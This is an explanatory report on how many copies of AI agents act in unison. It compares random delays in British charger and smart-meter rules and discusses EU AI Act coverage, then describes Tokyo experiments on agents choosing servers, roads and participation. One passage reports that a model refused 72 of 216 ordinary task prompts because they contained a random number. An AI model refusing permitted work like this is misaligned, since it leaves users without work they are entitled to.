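A laboratory could send one agent the same trigger 200 times and record how long it waits before acting. With an average wait of 150 seconds, this would take a little over eight hours, or much less if several copies ran in parallel. Because the agent's ordinary thinking time also varies, the laboratory would have to measure it separately in runs with the delay switched off. With 200 results, a standard statistical test would nearly always catch a delay in which 65% of the waits fell in the first half of the window.

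Testing a single agent would miss a shared random seed, because each copy's waits look random on their own. The laboratory would also have to start, say, 50 copies from the same image and trigger them together. If the waits are independent and in whole seconds, about four of the 1,225 possible pairs will match by chance. If all 50 match, the copies will act at the same time, however random each one's waits looked alone. The 50.2 Hz inverters also passed their individual tests.

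These tests are possible because the delay is ordinary code. If the developer replaces the model, the laboratory's result for the delay still holds as long as the delay code and its settings are unchanged.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Such a requirement could fit into the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, although that procedure was designed for other purposes. A company must complete the assessment before it puts a high-risk AI system on the market. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For most of these uses, the company checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing procedures. The EU is still phasing these duties in.

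The Act, like the British charger rules, relies on the seller's own declaration. But British law sets a specific number, 600 seconds, while the Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy, human oversight and robustness, and leaves the details to European standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised may presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity. The list does not include the joint behaviour of many copies of a system. Robustness is the closest subject, because the Act requires high-risk systems to cope with errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. A committee could interpret that requirement to include synchronised action, but it is uncertain whether any draft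 standard does so.

A robustness standard would not cover most of the relevant agents, because an ordinary shopping or travel agent is not high-risk under the Act and needs no conformity assessment. The Act's risk management duties also concern harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a crashed booking site rarely causes. The separate duties to assess systemic risks from the largest general-purpose models are a poor fit for population effects, because they fall on the model's provider, while the code that makes an agent wait usually belongs to whoever built the agent. A delay requirement would therefore probably need new legislation, as it did in Britain.

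### Lost speed and the advantage of not waiting

The delay matters little for a car, since it averages five minutes in a charge that takes hours, and even the longest delay postpones less than 1.2 kWh. The manufacturers' trade association, BEAMA, has still asked the government to minimise the delay in the new rules, and it opposes random delays for home heating altogether, as Heating and Ventilating reported. For AI agents, how much a delay matters depends on whether anyone is waiting. Five minutes makes no difference when an agent reorders printer paper overnight, but it is a long time for somebody booking a taxi.

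Rules can exempt urgent tasks, but these exemptions are harder to limit for agents than for chargers. An inspector can verify the contract or physical fact that exempts a charger, such as the source of its electricity. If deployers could exempt a task by labeling it urgent, they would soon label most tasks urgent.

Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 agents want 100 concert tickets, and 950 of them wait a random time while 50 order at once. The 50 all get tickets, and the other 950 compete for the remaining 50, so each has about a 5% chance. No developer would keep the delay for long. A driver who cancels the charger's delay gains a few minutes but takes nothing from the neighbours. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) gives a related reason for not exempting small firms, namely that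 grid stability depends on the whole market complying. For scarce goods, it would be better for the seller to collect orders for a few minutes and draw lots, so that ordering first gives no advantage.

### Agents outside any certified product

Even the charger rule has gaps. Drivers can avoid the delay by plugging a simple cable into a household socket, and BEIS's central scenario assumed that a quarter of the buyers who would have chosen a basic charger would do this instead. A timer in the car is less of a gap, because a compliant charger still applies the random delay when the timer starts a charge.

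Anyone with some programming skill can build an agent from downloaded weights, and there is then no point of sale where an inspector could ask for a statement of compliance. Partial compliance would still give a service some protection from overload. If a tenth of the 100,000 chargers ignored the delay, the sudden jump would be 70 MW instead of 700 MW. Since a few model families and agent products seem to account for much of the market, a rule that reached only those would remove a large part of the surge. It would do little in a race for tickets, because the agents outside the rule would win.

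### The same choice a few minutes later

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents and ten suppliers, a random delay did not reduce the number of failed orders, because the agents had all chosen the same supplier before they waited. It therefore matters whether an agent waits before or after choosing. This issue did not arise under regulation 11, because a charger has no choice to reconsider after the delay.

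Suppose the agents all rank the ten suppliers in the same order, and each supplier can fill 100 orders and shows its remaining stock. If each agent waits out its random delay before it reads the stock and decides, the first hundred orders go to the favourite, the next hundred to the second choice, and so on until nearly everyone is served. The agents are still identical, but they choose different suppliers because the stock they see reflects earlier orders. Orders arrive at about 1.7 a second over ten minutes, so if an agent takes five seconds to read and order, about eight orders fail each time a supplier sells out, and those agents can look again.

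A rule for agents should therefore require them to wait before they last read the information they act on, and the laboratory should check that they do by changing the stock or price during the delay. The delay doesn't help if the information updates too late. For example, drivers choosing between two roads may see no congestion until they have all set off. Agents in that position need another way to vary their choices, such as choosing at random.

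## Random numbers for AI agents: the University of Tokyo experiments

Agents that cannot see one another's choices in time can still spread out if each chooses at random. Engineers have built a random number into the hardware of some household devices for this purpose. Two University of Tokyo experiments, dated October and November 2026, tested whether language models can vary their choices on their own and what happens when ordinary software supplies the random number instead.

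### The random number in a British smart meter

Britain's electricity smart meters use two stored values to delay their switching. The Smart Metering Implementation Programme's *Smart Metering Equipment Technical Specifications 2 (SMETS2)* (2018) defines them as a random number between 0 and 1 that never changes, and a limit of 0 to 1,799 seconds that an authorised party can change remotely. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0018 ‘Standard Electricity Distributor Configuration Settings’ Annex A*, a proposed amendment to the industry's rules, the meter multiplies the limit by its random number, rounds to the nearest second, and waits that long before it changes tariff or switches a load it controls, such as a storage heater. The amendment proposes a limit of 600 seconds, so a meter with the number 0.37 would switch 222 seconds late every night.

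This is a per-unit offset. The random number sets a household's place in the queue and the limit sets the queue's length, so an operator can lengthen the ramp without knowing any household's number. German grid operators needed a list of inverter types to spread out the inverters' cut-off frequencies, but random numbers cover the range evenly without one.

A fixed place in the queue puts a household at little disadvantage, because the meter delays the tariff change by the same amount as the load. The cheap period starts and ends late but lasts as long as everyone else's. The 30-minute cap on the offset is a bigger drawback. Electricity North West, a distribution grid operator, considered using the offset to soften the surge in demand when power returns after an outage, but found that the cap and firmware constraints made it less effective in winter, when heat pumps take a long time to recover.

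Each instance of an agent needs its own random number. If the number were in the file from which the deployer starts the copies, they would all have the same one, as they would with a shared seed. Each instance also needs a new number for every decision, because agents compete for things that run out, and an agent that always drew 0.98 would always be late.

### Sampling as a source of variety

A language model appears to have randomness built in. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and software then draws one according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, two copies of a model can answer the same prompt differently.

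Sampling adds more variety when the probabilities are spread more evenly across the options. If each of 1,000 agents has a 98% chance of choosing the same supplier, about 980 will choose it and about 20 will go elsewhere. Models that reason before answering can vary even less, since sampling may change the wording of their reasoning but not the conclusion.

The Tokyo team, Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari, left sampling on. OpenAI's interface showed a temperature of 1.0, at which software samples from the model's probabilities without changing them. The agents still often acted in unison, so anyone who relies on sampling alone needs to measure how much variety it produces.

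### How a model turns an identifier into a decision

In the October study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, each agent learned that it belonged to a group whose members would either participate or stay out. The group's goal was for a fraction *q* of its members, such as one third, to participate. The agents could not communicate with one another. The group's loss was (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the fraction that participated, so a group did badly if too many or too few took part.

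The prompt did not ask for random choices. It contained an irrelevant subject line and, in most conditions, a 32-digit hexadecimal number (digits 0 to 9 and a to f) of the kind software uses to identify records.

The team tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whenever the models reasoned before answering, their choices depended on the identifier. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models followed what the team calls a threshold rule. They behaved as if they divided the identifier by 2¹²⁸, the number of possible identifiers, to get a fraction between 0 and 1, and participated when that fraction was below *q*. For a target of one third, identifiers that start with 0 to 4 are below the threshold and those that start with 6 to f are above it, so the later digits matter only for identifiers that start with 5.

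Other models used different arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini tended to participate when the identifier was divisible by 1/*q*, which is 3 for a target of one third. Claude Sonnet 5 did this mainly at that target. GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 followed neither rule when reasoning was off. The team inferred this from the models' answers, not from their internal computations.

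For one agent working alone, the threshold rule works reasonably well. Random identifiers fall evenly across the range, so over many identifiers the agent participates 29% to 33% of the time, against a target of one third. But the randomness comes from the identifier, not the agent. When the team asked the threshold models the same question twice, they gave the same answer in 78% to 92% of cases, compared with about 50% for independent draws.

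Models from different companies also used the same rule. GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected if they had chosen independently. This comparison was exploratory, and the team did not test groups that mixed the models. If the result holds, a population split evenly between OpenAI and Google models could respond to a shared identifier almost as if it ran on one model. A model diversity requirement that counts providers might then fail to prevent correlated choices. Models that used different rules agreed less, so agreement depends on the rule rather than the company.

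### Groups of four with shared and private identifiers

The team then formed groups of four agents with a target of one third, using 64 groups for each model and condition. When all four agents received the same random identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, 19% and 22% of the groups would have been unanimous.

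The average participation rate did not change. If the shared identifier has the value 0.2, all four agents participate, and if it has the value 0.7, none do. Over many identifiers, about a third of agents participate, even though hardly any single group comes near the target. Checking only the average rate would therefore not reveal the problem.

The loss does show the problem. Four independent agents that each participate with probability one third have an expected loss of 1/18, or 0.056. If they always make the same choice, all four participate a third of the time, with a loss of 4/9, and none do the rest of the time, with a loss of 1/9, for an average of 0.22. The team measured 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. A group in which nobody ever participated would have had a lower loss, 0.11.

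Giving each agent its own identifier solves this only if the identifier's leading digits are random. Many databases and programming libraries use a format called UUIDv7, which begins with the time of creation in milliseconds, so identifiers created at the same moment are different but start with the same digits. In September 2026, those digits put every new UUIDv7 identifier at about 1/157 of the range, far below one third. The threshold rule therefore brought in 95% of the GPT-6 Sol agents and 93% of the Gemini agents, and the loss rose to 0.385 and 0.368, respectively. The leading digits change so slowly that new UUIDv7 identifiers will stay below 1% of the range until about 2059.

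Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 did not work either. GPT-6 Sol participated in 92% of groups as agent 1, 2% as agent 2, 100% as agent 3 and 34% as agent 4. A model may respond to serial numbers in unintended ways, though a deployer might well see them as an obvious per-unit offset.

A private random number or a private, fully random identifier did reduce the losses of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini, to between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the 0.056 for independent choices. Given a private random number, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when that number was below one third, in all 768 answers. This takes little more than comparing two numbers, which a line of code can do as well.

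If exactly one agent in each group of four participated, the loss would be 0.007, which is lower than under independence. But somebody would have to assign that role, and the agents in these groups could not communicate.

### Telling agents to randomise

A deployer who noticed the problem would probably first try improving the prompt. The team added a sentence telling each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Sharing the identifier raised the loss by 0.12 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, down from 0.17 for both without the added sentence.

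When the agents had no identifier, the same sentence led GPT-6 Sol to participate in 3% of answers and Gemini in none. Staying out was the more likely answer for each agent individually, and nearly every agent gave it. If the agents had been customers choosing whether to use a service, almost none would have used it.

When the team renamed the shared field from "agent_id" to "record_id", which suggests a document instead of the agent, the share of unanimous GPT-6 Sol groups fell only to 59%, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When agents received both a private agent identifier and a shared record identifier, they relied on the private one, and the loss stayed close to that with private identifiers alone. So a deployer who gives each agent a private identifier does not have to remove every shared one from the prompt, which would often be impossible because an order or alert needs its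 reference number.

Removing the identifiers would not fully solve the problem, because GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on irrelevant subject lines in Japanese when there was no identifier. In a separate task, models selecting customer requests for human checking followed random numbers drawn by ordinary software far more reliably than they followed instructions to be random.

These results may not generalise far, because the groups had only four members, each agent made a single decision with invented inputs and no tools, and most of the models had no dated version number. The team made 89 predictions in advance, and 21 failed. The threshold rule is best understood as a behaviour of particular models given particular prompts, and a deployer cannot assume that a future model will follow it.

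### Nine agents and two servers

A target of one third is artificial, because real agents seldom know what fraction of a population ought to act. In their second experiment, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent only its own job to complete (*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*).

The agents had to choose between two simulated servers, A and B. Server A had just recovered from an outage, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents still had a job to submit and one round remained. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Every agent saw an accurate record of a recent successful request to A, which showed that it was working again.

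GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed an average of 2.12 jobs without the record and 6.00 with it. They then stopped improving because all nine went to A, which turned three away while B was idle. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also sent nearly all their requests to A and completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent about two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88.

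If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is the smaller of *m* and 6 plus the smaller of *b* and 2. Sending seven agents to A and two to B completes eight jobs, the maximum. Agents that choose independently cannot arrange such a split, but if each chooses A with probability 0.74, they complete 7.40 jobs on average, the most that independent choice can achieve. Even then, the group completes all eight jobs only about 54% of the time, because chance often sends too many or too few agents to A.

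Telling GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A more often under one layout of the status report and less often under another, and the two changes cancelled out. The number was another input that all the agents shared, so they could all draw the same conclusion from it. In the team's two-road experiment, a warning about other drivers had a similar effect.

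The crowding did no harm when there was enough capacity or time. With six jobs instead of nine, all fitted on A. With a second round, the three rejected agents could try again, and all nine jobs were finished. Deployers therefore need random choice only where demand exceeds what the favourite option can handle before the deadline. Where there is time to retry, a random delay and current information may be enough.

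### Why the grouping changed the result

Ezaki and colleagues then added a private random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed more jobs, possibly because the agents' different numbers led them to spread out, or because having any number in the prompt changed how the models chose.

The team generated 24 random numbers and used each one in nine prompts, for a total of 216. They grouped the same prompts in two ways. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, each had a different number. The table gives the average number of jobs completed out of a possible eight.

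| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose server A in 160 of 216 decisions when the group shared a number and in 158 when the numbers differed, so the average agent behaved almost identically in both arrangements. The arrangements differed in which agents had to share the servers.

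A simplified version of Sol's behaviour shows why groups whose agents have different numbers complete more jobs. In this version, an agent chooses A when its number is below 0.74 and B otherwise. If all nine agents have the same number, the whole group goes to A 74% of the time and completes six jobs, and goes to B 26% of the time and completes two. The average is 4.96 jobs, close to the measured 5.12. If the numbers differ, typically about seven agents go to A and two to B, and the expected result is 7.40 jobs, close to the measured 7.25. Of the 24 actual shared-number groups, 17 sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs.

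With GPT-6.1 Sol, giving every agent in the group the same random number was worse than giving them none. A deployer could do this by accident, for example if its software draws one random number each morning and inserts it into the instructions of every agent it starts that day. As with a shared seed, testing the agents one by one would not reveal the mistake.

### Models that ignored the number

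Sol used its number fairly consistently. In an earlier test with the same servers, it never chose B in the 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of the 66 where the number was 0.7 or higher. It worked out a suitable threshold without being told to. Nobody knows whether it would choose a different one if the servers had different capacities.

Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever the number was. GPT-6 Luna chose B in only four of 216 decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 72 of 216 prompts that contained a number. The team counted refusals as waiting, and Opus completed 5.71 jobs on average, slightly fewer than without the number.

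An explicit rule helped some models. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and left the others free to choose, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of its agents that were free to choose also chose B. A complete rule, which also told all the other agents to choose A, produced 7.46 jobs with Haiku and Sol, which followed it exactly. That is slightly above 7.40 only because the numbers drawn happened to be favourable. Luna did no better with the complete rule than with the partial one.

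Setting the threshold in a rule like this requires knowing how many agents are competing and how much each server can handle. The figure of 0.22 is about 2/9, the two places on B divided by the nine agents. A deployer without this information can still add a random number, but it can't calculate the right threshold.

### Agents compared with a coin toss

Earlier evidence also suggests that models share a limited resource poorly without help. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each of 30 to 100 rounds whether to request a resource with room for one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity and the size of the group, and they saw how many had requested the resource in recent rounds.

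The baseline was a calibrated coin toss, in which each agent requests the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two places, that probability is one half, and overload, meaning three or four requests at once, occurs in 5 of 16 cases, or 31.25%. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

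The difference between small and large models is weak evidence that greater ability makes matters worse. The groups were tiny, and the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are also old. The gap between both groups and the coin toss is harder to dismiss, although the personalities may account for some of it.

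Agents can overload a resource by requesting it too often as well as by acting in unison. In groups of three with one place, agents that the prompt described as optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and cautious agents in 25%, about the same as the calibrated toss. The optimists' choices hardly moved together from round to round, but they requested the resource nearly all the time. The UUIDv7 identifiers caused the same kind of failure in Tokyo, mainly because they made the participation rate far too high. A calibrated draw corrects both faults by setting the rate and making the choices independent.

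Caution can also leave agents without the resource for long periods. Among the agents that Mori and Johnson classed as conservative, the longest run without obtaining it averaged 73.5 rounds. A calibrated random draw would have given each of them a regular share.

Mori and Johnson also compared two ways of adding randomness, changing the sampling temperature and having software reverse the agent's final decision 15% of the time. They report that reversing decisions preserved more variety, as one would expect, since it acts on the decision itself. But 15% is a small correction. If four agents all make the same choice and software independently reverses each one with that probability, all four still act alike about 52% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each agent flipped a fair coin.

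### Where to make the draw

Ordinary software outside the model should make the random draw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* recommends that trusted code generate a fresh random number for each decision, and that nobody who sends requests to the agent be able to influence or predict the number.

The software can then use the number in two ways. It can put the number in the prompt, which is easy to add to an existing agent but relies on the model to use it, and the results for Haiku, Luna and Opus show how that can fail. Or the model can list the acceptable options and let the software choose among them. A travel agent, for example, might return three suitable flights with the number of free seats on each, and the software would pick one at random, with each flight's chance proportional to its free seats. The random choice then no longer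 depends on how the model handles numbers, so it still works if the model is replaced. The team did not test this second method with its servers, but the calculations for independent choices apply to it directly.

An inspector can check this code as easily as the code for a random delay, and the deployer can record each random number to reconstruct later why an agent chose a particular supplier.

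Choosing at random takes almost no computing, only a few lines of code and perhaps a few extra words in a prompt. But when the options are not equally good, some customers lose out for the benefit of the group. If the second-cheapest supplier charges 3% more, the customers whose agents draw it pay 3% more. They may fairly object that they hired an agent to find the best price. Drawing only among equally good options avoids this, and excluding any option more than, say, 1% worse than the best limits it.

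### Why a single deployer has little reason to add a draw

In the two-server experiment, when all nine agents chose A, each had a 6 in 9 (67%) chance of success. If one of them moved to B, it would be certain to succeed, and each of the other eight would have a 75% chance. The group would complete one more job, but the agent that moved would get only a third of that gain, and the other eight would share the rest.

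If a deployer knew that all the other agents were choosing A, it would do better to choose B every time than to draw at random. If the other eight were already drawing at the best rate, 74% for A, an agent would succeed 86% of the time by choosing A and 71% by choosing B, so its deployer would do better to always choose A.

If every deployer reasons this way and knows the capacities and the number of competitors, the population settles where A and B offer the same chance of success. Ezaki and colleagues put this balance at an 81% probability of choosing A, with 7.29 expected jobs. At that point, a single deployer gains nothing from a random draw, and the group loses only about a tenth of a job compared with the best independent choice. Self-interest would therefore do little damage in this example if agents reached the balance, but none of the five models came near it.

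Most deployers would not notice the problem. When an agent fails a third of the time at a busy server, the failures look like bad luck, because its owner cannot see that the other eight agents made the same choice for the same reason.

A firm that runs all nine agents, however, would complete 7.40 jobs on average instead of 6.00 and keep the whole gain. It could complete all eight by assigning seven agents to A and two to B. The server operator also wants both servers busy and can see the requests arrive, so it could send each agent a private random number or assign it a server. Ezaki and colleagues suggest having a coordinating AI that can see the pending jobs assign them one by one, updating the remaining capacity after each. They also propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduling program that has the same information, which would show whether assigning the jobs requires an AI.

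## Sending different signals to different agents: the two-road experiment

The sender of a shared input can vary it by giving different groups of agents different messages, or the same message at different times. The agents then don't need private random numbers. British electricity companies have staggered signals in this way since the 1980s. In 2026 the Tokyo team that ran the random-number experiments tried something similar on language models, after finding that sending every agent the same well-meant sentence could cause a lasting traffic jam.

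### Radio groups for storage heaters

Many British homes without gas heat their water and storage heaters overnight, at a cheap rate. To stop these heaters from all switching on together, the industry built a radio system that became fully operational in 1984, according to the Energy Networks Association's *Radio teleswitch*. The BBC's long-wave Radio 4 signal carries the switching data, and each network operator has codes that reach only its own block of meters. In 2014 the system controlled heating for about 1.8 million customers, according to the *PSRG Dynamic Switching Consultation* (2014) from Elexon, the company that settles accounts in the British electricity market.

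Larkin's *Radio Tele-switching Arrangements*, slides published by the energy regulator Ofgem, explains that suppliers set the switching times for groups of meters and that all meters with the same group code respond together. The parts of mainland Scotland with managed night-time load use five switching patterns, each with different group codes. About a fifth of these customers therefore switch at the same moment, according to DCUSA's *DCP 326 Change Proposal Form* (2019), a proposal to amend the industry's agreement on using distribution networks. Larkin credits the radio system with reducing network peaks by up to 25%, though some of that reduction probably comes from moving demand into the night rather than from staggering it.

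### One warning for fifty drivers

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose every morning between two identical roads. All ran on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. A road that carries *n* of the *N* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so both roads take 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly, and a road that carries everyone takes 100. Each agent knew which roads it had taken on the last five days and how long each trip took. It also received the day's traffic broadcast but could not see the others' choices.

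The team simulated 60 days, ten times for each of four broadcasts:

| Broadcast to all 50 agents | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| No report | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that had been less crowded | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so that road might become congested | 95 |

Drivers who each chose a road by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes. With no report, nearly every agent changed roads every day and the jam moved back and forth. With the warning, the jam stayed on one road, which about 96% of the agents used, and this continued when the team extended the runs to 100 days. When the split was 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have saved 69 by being the only one to switch.

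The likely explanation is that the agents all anticipated one another in the same way. Suppose road A was crowded yesterday, so the broadcast names road B and adds that many drivers will probably switch to it. An agent that believes this expects B to fill up and stays on A. This would be sensible if the other drivers reacted in different ways, but the other 49 agents run on the same model and have read the same broadcast, so nearly all of them stay on A too. B remains nearly empty, and the next morning's broadcast repeats the message. In one run the team analysed, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Stated reasons don't prove how the model reached its choices, but these are consistent with this explanation.

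Thinking one step further might not help. An agent could expect everyone else to avoid B and therefore choose B, but if all 50 do the same, they all end up on B. In a game like this, any conclusion is wrong if every agent reaches it.

The agents did not correct the mistake with experience either. In groups of 20, agents that had a slow trip switched roads the next day only 3% of the time, and the few that had a fast trip on the empty road nearly always went back to the crowded one. Describing some agents in the prompt as relaxed about delays and others as impatient did not spread them across the two roads. Under every broadcast, the prompt also asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have strengthened the effect.

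### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues then formed groups of 20 in which some agents received the tip and the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times. The middle column below shows the share of agents expected to take the road that was less crowded the day before, assuming each kind of agent behaves as it does in a group made up only of that kind.

| Warned agents out of 20 | Expected share on the less crowded road | Measured travel time (minutes) |
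|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 71 |
| 5 | 53% | 65 |
| 10 | 37% | 69 |
| 15 | 20% | 80 |
| 20 | 4% | 95 |

Travel time is lowest when a minority of agents receives the warning, because the two messages have opposite effects. About 70% of the agents that see yesterday's times take the road that was less crowded yesterday, which is too many for an even split, while only about 4% of the warned agents take it. If *x* is the warned share, the share of all agents on that road is 0.70(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x*, which equals one half when *x* is about 0.30. With five warned agents, about 10.4 of the other 15 and 0.2 of the warned five take that road, so the roads carry 10.6 and 9.4 cars.

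This calculation puts the minimum in the right place but underestimates the travel time, predicting about 60 minutes with five warned agents, compared with the measured 65. Mixing the messages balances the roads on average, but the split still varies from day to day, and trips take longer on average when it is uneven. If all 20 drivers tossed a coin, they would average 62 minutes, so giving each agent a private random number should work slightly better than the best mixture, provided the agents use it.

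In groups of 50, the best result was 63.5 minutes, with 12 agents warned. That is hardly better than the 64 minutes when every agent received only the tip. For this model, staggering undid the harm from a badly chosen message about as well as deleting the warning would have.

### Other models

The team gave the tip, with and without the warning, to groups of 50 agents on other models and found that a message that works well for one model can work badly for another. The table shows the average travel time and, in brackets, the share of agents that took the road named in the tip.

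| Model | Tip alone | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 64 (54%) | 95 (4%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 (58%) | 75 (21%) |
| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92 (5%) | 90 (7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 (26%) | 89 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79 (24%) | 83 (13%) |

The warning made agents avoid the named road in every case except GPT-6 Luna, which already avoided it after the tip alone. With the warning, Claude and Gemini agents changed roads more often than GPT-5.4 mini agents without reasoning, and no Claude or Gemini population met the team's criteria for being stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason reduced the harm from the warning but did not remove it. An operator who chose the tip alone after testing GPT-5.4 mini could have seen the average rise from 64 to 92 minutes when deployers upgraded to the newer GPT-6 Luna.

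Mixing messages can balance the two roads only if one message sends more than half the agents to the named road and another sends fewer than half. Claude took that road 26% of the time after the tip and 13% after the warning, so no mixture of these two messages should balance the roads. Yesterday's travel times might push agents the other way. In four runs with Claude and Gemini, about 92% of agents receiving those times changed roads from one day to the next, which suggests that most were choosing whichever road had been emptier the day before. The team did not test mixtures with either model.

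Giving agents more information can also lengthen their trips. When the team added yesterday's travel times to the bare tip for GPT-5.4 mini, the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes because even more agents chose the emptier road.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Six groups received yesterday's times and six received the tip and warning. These groups averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about the same as choosing roads by coin toss, while GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96.

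People did not need staggered signals because they reacted differently to the same message. Some usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the game. By contrast, 98 of the 100 agents that received the warning took the named road less than 10% of the time. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites similar balance among people in experiments from the 1990s, where the number entering a market of limited capacity settled near the efficient level, although individual choices remained hard to predict. The comparison with agents is inexact, however, because the instructions for people did not ask them to anticipate others.

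Another 24 groups of 20 mixed people with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents out of 20 | Agents' average time (minutes) | People's average time (minutes) | Whole group (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 67 | 57 | 62 |
| 15 | 80 | 44 | 71 |

With 15 agents, all of them took the same road in 80% of rounds. A road with 15 cars takes 80 minutes and a road with the other five takes 40, close to the average times for agents and people respectively. The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, even though they later guessed the share of agents poorly, with an average estimate of 63% when the true share was 25%. The team first filled the rooms that needed more people, so differences between the groups may partly reflect whether people arrived early or late.

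These results suggest that people can make up for a minority of synchronised agents, but not for a large majority. If 15 of 20 drivers take one road, the split is 15 to 5 even when the other five all take the other road.

### How the format of a report changes the response

The sender of a shared report also decides its format, for example whether a website shows demand as a few figures or as a chart. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, by the same team, tested the effect of format with 17 agents at positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to move forward, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to align. The team measured alignment on a scale from 0, for positions spread evenly, to 1, for all agents at the same point.

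One description summarised the positions in six numbers. Two others listed how many of the other agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle, and differed only in how they labelled the sections. The team also varied how far one choice moved an agent. With the larger movement, GPT-5.4 mini agents reached an average alignment of 0.996 with the six numbers, and 0.73 and 0.51 with the two lists. They locked together in all six runs with the numbers and in none with the lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents instead locked together in all six runs with either list and in none with the numbers.

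So if a marketplace has agents on both models, neither format may be safe for all of them. Redesigning its data feed could also synchronise agents that had been acting independently, even if the agents and the facts they receive stay the same.

The six numbers also leave out detail that the lists contain, so the team tested layout separately. It froze 48 states from the runs and showed each one to GPT-5.4 mini in every format. The two lists contained the same information, but the model's choices differed between them about three times as much as between repeated tests of the same list. Adding irrelevant text to the six numbers changed its choices even more. The team did not test whether layout alone can synchronise a population.

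The same sensitivity could help with staggering. A website could give every agent the same facts but show half of them one layout and half another, so no agent would get less information. But the direction of the effect would have to be measured for each model, and nobody has tried mixing layouts within a group.

### Who controls the signal

A staggered signal needs a sender that can tell groups apart and has a reason to switch them at different times. The British radio system shows how easily this arrangement can break down. Distribution network operators bear the cost of a local surge, and they previously managed the switching schedules on the suppliers' behalf. With smart meters, only suppliers can set the times. In Elexon's *Settlement of Dynamically Switched Meters* (2014), a collection of consultation responses, UK Power Networks describes the worst case as a supplier with one standard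 setting that switches all its customers' heating at exactly the same time. In *Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement (DCUSA) DCP204* (2016), Ofgem approved random variation in smart meters' switching times to keep the switching staggered.

The operator of a marketplace or booking service is usually best placed to stagger signals to AI agents, because it can send each account a different message and see which options become crowded. But it may also want to steer customers towards the products that earn it the most, and a customer cannot check a private message against what others received. A model provider is less well placed, since it reaches only the agents on its own model. For public information such as news reports, no single party controls what every agent reads. In financial markets, fair-disclosure rules generally aim to stop companies from telling some investors price-sensitive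 news before others.

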